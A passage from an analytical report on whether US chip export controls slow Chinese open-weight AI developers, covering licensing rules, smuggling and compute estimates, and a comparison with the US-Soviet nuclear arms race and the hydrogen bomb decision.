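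In December 2025 President Trump cleared sales of the much stronger H200. Since 15 January, officials have judged each application separately instead of presuming they would refuse it (BIS, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A seller can ship China at most half as many units of a product as it has shipped to US customers. Hardly any chips moved at first, and in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the quantity was "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping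 US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

The Chinese government now causes part of the shortage itself. In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the government, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, the older chip that analysts use as a unit of compute, so the chips in Hong Kong amount to almost as much compute as Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

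The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers rented computers. Until then, Chinese companies could generally use American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) says the rule should stop them from using remote access to get round the limits on shipments. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips are for a data centre that will provide more than a certain amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 H200s. Any serious attempt to train a leading model would exceed that threshold.

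Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce Secretary judged that buyers there were unusually likely to pass chips on (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

### How large the compute advantage is

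Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on customs records, of where AI chips have ended up since 2022. In that estimate, the United States has 72% of the compute and China has about 10%, including chips made in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Parrack's figure of 9 to 1, from October 2026, compares all the compute each country can use for AI, whether for research or for running models.

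Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. This excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 3% of the world total. Including them raises China's share to about 8%.

Counting chips by location also understates the computing power Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out chips they rent abroad. If ByteDance trains a model on chips in Malaysia, those chips count toward Malaysia's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports an estimate that includes Western cloud services and puts China's total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A second estimate, based on Chinese AI companies' computing needs, came to 2.8 million, though its author calls the method partly guesswork.

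### Smuggling, rented data centres and Chinese chips

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Prosecutors and journalists had reported about 282,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing outside China, half of them in a single case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI adjusted that figure for false allegations and undetected smuggling and got a median of 530,000. It made a second estimate by multiplying the number of dealers inside China by their likely sales, and got 700,000. The range is wide mainly because the authorities might detect anything from 10% to 80% of the trade.

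Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds at least $11 billion of suspicious shipments in 2026. Such mismatches can be innocent, because countries record the origin of goods differently and the figures include ordinary servers. The prices are better evidence, because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis, the firm behind the analysis, sells data on the chip trade. It estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips now in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power.

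The November rule already seems to be disrupting the rental business. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

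China's own factories can't yet make up the difference. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks that share could fall to 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an IFP estimate that Huawei's output in 2026 will be 1–2% of American production.

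According to Chan, Chinese chips made up 41% of China's own market in 2025. But that market is small by American standards, and Chinese chips are less powerful. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so they have to print the finest patterns in several passes on older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei's large data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Cottier (2026) in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

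Huawei got much of its early supply because the controls failed. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, unknowingly made about 3 million pieces of silicon for Huawei, which ordered them through a Chinese front company. RAND estimates that they are equivalent to about a million H100s, which is more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled chips.

### Why a country short of chips can still make a good model

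RAND argues that controls have more effect on a whole AI industry than on any one training run. A country with a tenth of America's compute can still put enough of it into one model to compete, but it can't train many models or supply them to everyone.

Training one model can take a very small share of a country's compute. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 implies that about 1,900 H100s could train it in 60 days, if each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so this would use about 0.1% of them. A run a hundred times as large would use about 10% in the same time.

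According to RAND, the chip shortage mostly limits how many companies can compete at the frontier, how many models they can train at once and how many customers they can serve. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers after unveiling Kimi K3. RAND considers these limits very important because it thinks using AI throughout the economy matters more than having the best model. They matter much less for the ratchet objection, because a single strong model sets the capability available to everyone once its weights are public. If controls left China with one good open-weight developer instead of six, people could still download that developer's models.

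A shortage of computing capacity may even encourage developers to release their models' weights, because a company that can't serve all its customers gives up less revenue by letting others run its model. Moonshot's case doesn't prove this, because the company ran out of capacity after it had announced that it would release the weights.

One weakness in RAND's argument is that developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai need much more compute for experiments than for the final training run, so a general shortage should delay the next model too. RAND also expected China to match American models by the end of 2025, but the gap on the ECI was growing at the time. Its warning that controls might have more effect as training runs grow is more convincing. RAND estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's, which would also require more electricity and engineering.

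### Whether scarcity made followers more efficient

Some critics think the controls backfired by forcing Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. Chan gives several examples. DeepSeek developed a form of attention (the mechanism a model uses to relate each word to earlier text) that needs less computing and memory, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot and Alibaba store their models' weights as less precise numbers, which makes them cheaper to run.

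The controls probably encouraged some of this work, but Chan also attributes it to a lack of money. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Start-ups with so much less money would have had to economise even if they could buy any chip. American developers are also working on low-precision models, even though they have far more compute.

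Efficiency would also have to improve a lot to make up for the missing chips. Moonshot reports a 250% gain, which makes it 3.5 times as efficient as before. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. Moonshot's gain would cancel that advantage if American companies had not improved their own methods too. Those companies can also apply what Moonshot and DeepSeek publish to more chips.

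If scarcity had made Chinese developers efficient enough to offset the chip shortage, the lag should also not have grown as much as it did during 2025. Mistral provides some evidence on the other side, since it can buy chips freely but its best open model scores well below those of Moonshot and DeepSeek. This evidence is not conclusive, because Mistral is only one French company and has its own funding and staffing problems.

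Chan also suggests that the controls could slow Chinese AI now but speed it up later, because they pushed the Chinese government to build a complete chip industry of its own. Judging by Huawei's output in 2026, any speed-up is probably still some years away.

### How the advantage wears off

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, so a chip shortage delays followers but doesn't stop them. The table shows the estimated delay, calculated with the same formula that was used earlier for a tenfold difference in budgets. The last two columns apply if distillation cuts a follower's compute needs to a third.

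| Leader's compute advantage | Software improves 10 times a year | Software improves 1.57 times a year | 10 times a year, with distillation | 1.57 times a year, with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 6 months | 19 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 7 times | 9 months | 29 months | 4 months | 13 months |
| 14 times | 12 months | 40 months | 7 months | 23 months |

Each doubling of the leader's advantage adds only about 3 months to the followers' delay if software improves quickly, or 10 months if it improves slowly. The United States would have to keep multiplying its advantage to keep lengthening the delay. The fourth column probably understates the delays because it partly counts distillation twice.

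Strict controls could also stop followers from buying better chips each year. With a sevenfold disadvantage, that would lengthen the delay from 9 months to 10 in the fast case, and from 29 months to 52 in the slow case. Controls are therefore much more effective if followers have to rely on published methods that improve slowly.

Chip export controls also don't restrict open-weight developers in countries they don't target. Amazon and Meta are among the five companies that owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and both publish model weights. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was less than three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December 2026, so if every Chinese open model disappeared, open models would fall back by no more than that.

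That is roughly the most that tighter controls on China could add to the lag at present, and it assumes that American companies would keep publishing models without Chinese competition. Having more chips also doesn't guarantee that a company will publish a better model. Amazon has far more chips than Moonshot, yet Moonshot published the better model, perhaps because Amazon put less effort into its own or held something back.

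### What the lag since 2022 shows

The lag shrank during 2024, though it should have grown after October 2022 if the controls had worked as intended from the start. This is weak evidence about the controls, because the best open models that year came from Mistral and Meta, which could buy whatever chips they wanted, and Chinese developers were still getting plenty of American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, five times the number of AI chips that Huawei reportedly made.

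The evidence since then is more consistent with the controls working, because followers' lag grew after the United States tightened the rules. But faster progress at the frontier and the leaders' growing secrecy could also explain the longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, which partly offset the tighter rules.

The controls have probably added a few months to the lag between frontier and open models, without stopping open models from following the frontier. If the controls have halved Chinese developers' compute, the formula gives an added delay of 3 to 10 months. The lower end is more likely, because the total lag is only six to eight months and Chinese developers would have had less money for chips anyway. As with a block on distillation, open models improve as fast as the frontier once the lag has adjusted, so racing still raises the capability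 of the models that anyone can download.

Chip export controls also limit how fast followers can advance on their own, so the controls could be more useful if the leaders slowed down. In case B of the invented model, a leader has to gain more than 1.5 points a month to keep its lead. If controls cut the followers' own progress by a quarter, the leader would need to gain just over 1.1 points a month.

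The November rule may be a better test of export controls than anything since 2022, because it restricts Chinese developers' access to rented compute but not American open-weight developers'. If it works, Chinese open models should fall further behind American ones from about the middle of 2027, once the models trained on chips rented before the rule have come out.

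## The nuclear arms race as a comparison

AI developers who trail the leaders have had only a few years to respond to them. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted about four decades, and historians have since read many of both governments' secret records. It therefore gives a longer view of how one side's advance affects the other, although bombs and AI models spread in very different ways.

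### Action and reaction

On 18 September 1967, US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara told news editors in San Francisco that a nuclear buildup by either superpower would trigger a response from the other. "It is precisely this action-reaction phenomenon that fuels an arms race," he said. Michael Krepon quotes the passage in *Action, Reaction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014).

McNamara thought the two sides' intentions made little difference, because each had to prepare for what the other might do. In the same *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), he recommended planning for "a worst plausible case". The United States had more than 2,200 nuclear weapons on alert, although by his estimate 400 would destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Much of the surplus was insurance against a surprise attack, but Soviet planners could easily read it as preparation for one. McNamara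 had helped to create the surplus. In December 1962 he told President Kennedy privately that he would take any reasonable estimate of the forces needed, double it and buy that.

George Rathjens, a scientist at MIT who had served on defence panels, developed the idea in *The Dynamics of the Arms Race* (1969). He warned that recent decisions by the two governments could leave both countries less secure. According to Krepon, Rathjens thought neither side could slow the race without knowing more about the other's weapons and intentions.

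McNamara and Rathjens were describing why a rival would want to build. The ratchet objection is mainly about a rival's ability to build: the leaders' work makes each new model easier for followers to build. Both can make a rival advance sooner, but they call for different remedies. Secrecy may keep followers from using the leaders' work, but if Rathjens was right, it also gives rivals more reason to build, because each side has to guess what the other is doing.

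### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, had put the idea into mathematics after serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. If x and y are the levels of arms of countries A and B, then

dx/dt = ay − mx + g

dy/dt = bx − ny + h

The terms ay and bx are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms mx and ny are what Richardson called fatigue, the cost of keeping up the arms a country already has. The constants g and h are grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. (Earlier in the report, g was the frontier's speed and h was home-grown progress. The letters have nothing in common here except their shape.)

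The two countries settle at a stable level if mn > ab, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. Suppose a and b are 0.2 a year, m and n are 0.3, and both grievances are 10 units a year. Then mn is 0.09 and ab is 0.04, and each country settles at 100 units of arms. If a and b double to 0.4, ab rises to 0.16 and their arms grow without limit. Starting from 100 units each, both countries would have about 444 units ten years later.

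The equations also show the effect of restraint by one side. The table starts from the stable case, in which each side has 100 units, and gives the eventual result if A's grievance falls to zero. In the second row, B builds entirely for its own reasons.

| | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| B reacts to A (b = 0.2, h = 10) | 40 | 60 |
| B ignores A (b = 0, h = 30) | 67 | 100 |

Both versions of B start with 100 units, so an observer at that point couldn't tell which one A was facing. The invented model of AI followers had the same problem, since either copying or the followers' own progress could produce the same lag.

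Evidence from real arms races is also inconclusive. Richardson thought that the exponential growth of European military spending from 1908 to 1914 supported his equations. But Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that domestic pressures in each country would produce the same curve. Smith also surveys later research and finds limited evidence that any pair of countries followed stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan came closer than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both tested nuclear weapons. Richardson said the equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and he did not expect them to hold like laws of physics.

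### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the clearest nuclear case of a follower using a leader's work. The Soviet atomic project was small until August 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima (Holloway, *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*). The Soviets tested their first bomb four years later, on 29 August 1949. It was a Soviet version of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and spies had supplied much of the design (Wellerstein and Geist 2017, *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*).

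Some American scientists and politicians wanted to answer the test with a hydrogen bomb, or "superbomb". It would use an atomic (fission) explosion to set off nuclear fusion and could be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its advisory committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to make an all-out effort to build it.

The General Advisory Committee (1949), in its report of 30 October, gave a concerted effort to build the hydrogen bomb a better than even chance of success within five years, but advised against it. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two who attended, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the country to invite others to join in a pledge not to build it. The committee still supported making more fission bombs and studying fusion on a small scale.

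The six thought humanity would be better off "not to have a demonstration of the feasibility of such a weapon". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build one anyway, but argued that an American programme would not deter it from trying and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate with. Supporters of the superbomb replied that the Soviet Union was bound to succeed in time, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power. President Truman sided with the supporters on 31 January 1950.

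| Date | Country | Test | Power (kilotons of TNT) | Type of bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10,000 | Two-stage, too heavy to use as a weapon |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 500 | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Joe 4 | 400 | Single-stage, some fusion |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15,000 | Two-stage |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1,600 | Two-stage |

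In a two-stage bomb, radiation from a fission explosion compresses a separate capsule of fusion fuel. Designers can make such a bomb almost as powerful as they like. Joe 4, which its designers called the "layer cake", instead had layers of uranium and fusion fuel inside a shell of ordinary explosive, which limited its power. Joe 4 therefore did not match the basic design of Mike. The Soviet Union took just over three years to match it.

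### How much the Soviet Union owed to the American programme

Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb probably affected when Soviet leaders decided to build their own. Goncharov, who had worked on the Soviet programme, used Soviet files to trace its history in *The Race Accelerates*. Soviet officials had recommendations ready by mid-1949 but put off a decision. They took the matter up within four days of Truman's announcement, and the government ordered a hydrogen bomb on 26 February 1950.

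Other evidence suggests that the Soviet programme was independent. Goncharov reports in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* that a Soviet physicist proposed using fission bombs to fuse light elements as early as September 1945. A *Research note* in *International Security* observes that Soviet writers don't cite Truman's decision as a stimulus, and attributes the Soviet decisions to internal pressures. An essay in *The New York Review of Books* found no sign that Stalin hesitated. Goncharov's dates are better evidence about timing, but they don't show that the Soviet Union would have decided against building the weapon if Truman had.

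Espionage helped much less with the hydrogen bomb than with the first atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed accounts of American ideas as they stood in 1946. But the main design he described doesn't work, and Soviet scientists spent years on their own version before giving up around the end of 1953. They invented the layer cake design themselves. Fuchs also passed on the idea of compressing the fuel with radiation, which turned out to be crucial, but Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that neither country's scientists yet understood how important it was.

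Soviet designers also learned little directly from the American tests. Holloway finds that they learned nothing of interest from the Mike test. But it alarmed Lavrenti Beria, the official in charge, who ordered every effort to go into the layer cake, a design quite different from Mike's.

Bravo had more effect. According to Goncharov, it convinced Soviet scientists that an efficient design for a very large bomb existed. They had already ruled out the design from 1946, and the layer cake couldn't be made that powerful, so they concluded that the design must have two stages. It took them about two months to work out how to use radiation.

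But Soviet scientists were already close to the final design. In January 1954, before Bravo, two of them had sketched a two-stage bomb that used gas pressure instead of radiation. Wellerstein and Geist think this sketch grew out of the layer cake, which became the second stage. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* describes three competing explanations of how the Soviet Union got from this sketch to the final design, so nobody can say how much time Bravo saved.

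### York's case for waiting

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York asked what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and tested Joe 4 in August 1953. The United States would then have detected the test and started its own crash programme, with better computers and more knowledge of fusion than it had in 1950.

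| | First American two-stage bomb | First Soviet two-stage bomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

In the probable case, Soviet designers have no American success to spur them until the mid-1950s, so they take two or three years longer. In the worst case they take no longer, and the two countries finish at about the same time. York thought even the worst case would have done little harm, because a country needs several years to turn one successful test into a large stock of weapons, and the United States could produce them faster. The United States would also have had the 500-kiloton fission bomb. Parrack's argument about AI is similar, since it relies on America's greater compute and not on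 having the best model first.

The Soviet records weaken York's probable case. Fallout from Mike apparently didn't give Soviet scientists the useful clues he suspected it had, and they were further along before Bravo than he could have known. But his conclusion that the United States could safely have waited still holds, because his worst case already assumes that American tests saved the Soviet Union no time.

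In York's best case, U.S. restraint would have delayed the superbomb long enough for Eisenhower and Khrushchev to agree not to build it, but he thought the chance of that was much less than even. Otherwise, restraint would have delayed the Soviet superbomb by a few years at most.

### Missile defence and multiple warheads

By 1967 the Soviet Union was building a missile defense system around Moscow. McNamara feared that the United States would respond by hugely increasing its own missile force. At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, that June, he tried to explain the danger to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused.

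Three months later, in the San Francisco speech, McNamara applied the same reasoning to the United States. He argued that if it built a heavy nationwide missile defence, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to cancel the advantage. Yet he also announced a lighter American system, which the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967) presents as a defence against China.

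The other new technology was the MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle), which lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. To see how MIRVs interact with defence, suppose a country has 100 missiles with one warhead each, and its rival builds 60 interceptors that each destroy one warhead.

| Step | Warheads | Interceptors | Warheads that get through |
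|---|---|---|---|
| Before the race | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The rival builds a defence | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| The country puts three warheads on each missile | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Both agree to ban defences | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Each step is a sensible response to the one before, but the rival ends up facing three times as many warheads as at the start. Something like this happened between the United States and the Soviet Union. By the time they agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, the United States had begun to deploy MIRVs, partly to overcome Soviet defences, and it kept them after the agreement. The Soviet Union deployed its own within a few years. Krepon considers this period one of the clearest examples of action and reaction.

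### Wohlstetter's forecasts and the domestic explanation

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called the action-reaction idea a "portentous tautology", because people could fit it to almost any event afterwards. In 1974 he tested one version, the claim that American officials habitually exaggerated Soviet plans and then built weapons to match.

In a 1976 account reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), Wohlstetter collected 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that Secretaries of Defense had presented since 1962. The middle of the forecast range was too high in only two of them, and the top of the range reached the true figure in only nine. For land-based missiles, the typical forecast predicted about a third of the launchers that the Soviet Union went on to add.

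Officials were slow to notice because they forecast totals instead of additions. In Wohlstetter's example, a rival adds 100 launchers every year and a forecaster always predicts 10. In the tenth year the forecaster predicts a total of 910 against a true figure of 1,000, which looks 91% right but again misses 90 of the 100 launchers added that year. Forecasts of AI capability can mislead in the same way. Someone who predicted in February 2026 that the best open model would reach 150 on the ECI by August would have been within 5% of the true score but foreseen only about 2 of the 9 points gained.

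Wohlstetter's figures are strong evidence against the claim that exaggerated forecasts drove the race in the 1960s. They provide less evidence about whether the Soviet Union was reacting to the United States, which had a large lead in missiles when the Soviet build-up began. Catching up can't explain the whole build-up, however, because Soviet launcher numbers kept rising after they passed the American total. Wohlstetter's figures also leave out the number of warheads on each missile, which MIRVs increased.

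Other critics think each country armed mainly for domestic reasons. Smith quotes the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who calls the action-reaction account "highly dubious, if not completely false" and blames each country's own armaments policy. McNamara partly agreed. He spoke of a "mad momentum" that creates pressure to buy far more of any working weapon than anyone needs, and he never managed to restrain the American armed services' requests. Harold Brown, a later Secretary of Defense who supported arms control, said the Soviets built up when America did, but also that "when we slow down, the Soviets build up".

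The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) complains that opponents of new American weapons still rely on the action-reaction account, and that few people know the history well enough to question it. The hydrogen bomb and MIRVs suggest that a rival's example influenced what each country built and when, though domestic pressure probably explains more about how many weapons it built.

### Where the comparison holds

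In both races, a leader's success gives followers a target and shows that it is within reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races makes its rivals more likely to race. This fits Stalin's response to Hiroshima well, but it fits the hydrogen bomb less well because the Soviet Union already had its own programme.

Katzke and Futerman use the spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that an American AI project would do its rivals' research for them. The history of the two Soviet bombs suggests that the benefit depends on what is stolen. Plans for a finished weapon that the United States had tested saved Soviet scientists a great deal of work, but descriptions of unfinished research misled them. A thief who took a finished AI model would be better off than either set of spies, because the weights work whether or not the thief understands them.

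The commission that urged Congress in 2024 to fund a Manhattan Project for AI drew the opposite lesson from the same history. But the original project began as a race against a German bomb, and Holloway notes that Germany had decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build one. The Americans kept racing after Germany had dropped out, and their success started a race with the Soviet Union. This history is relevant to AI if Brookings is right that Chinese policymakers care more about putting AI to use than about reaching superintelligence first.

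### Where it fails

Some writers on AI reject the comparison. Graylin calls the AI race a myth, and Grace questions whether racing is rational. Tegmark's "suicide race" differs from an arms race because it could destroy even the winner. Differences in how the two technologies spread matter more for the ratchet objection.

Even with a stolen bomb design, the Soviet Union still had to do most of the work. It had to make the explosive material, and by Holloway's account it had enough plutonium for a second bomb only on 1 November 1949 and for a third on 28 December. Copying model weights takes almost no work, so York's argument that production capacity matters more than the first test is much weaker for open models.

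The Soviet Union also kept its bombs to itself. American progress may have helped one hostile government, but it did not make superbombs available to every company and criminal group that wanted one. Governments can also dismantle bombs, as the Soviet Union did with its last layer cake bombs to reuse the materials, whereas nobody can withdraw an open model.

The United States also did not sell the Soviet Union access to its weapons. The closest thing to distillation was the study of fallout. After the Soviet test Joe 4, a panel of American physicists worked out from the debris that the bomb contained enriched uranium and did not use the American two-stage design. They had one explosion to learn from, whereas someone distilling a model can collect millions of its answers.

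The comparison is least reliable on deterrence. Both York and the advisory committee thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got the superbomb first, because America's older bombs could still destroy Soviet cities. This kind of deterrence works against a government that has cities to protect, but a company's older AI model does not deter an anonymous criminal who has downloaded a better one. Without deterrence, it is more harmful to let a careless developer reach a dangerous ability first, and also more harmful to make that ability public sooner.
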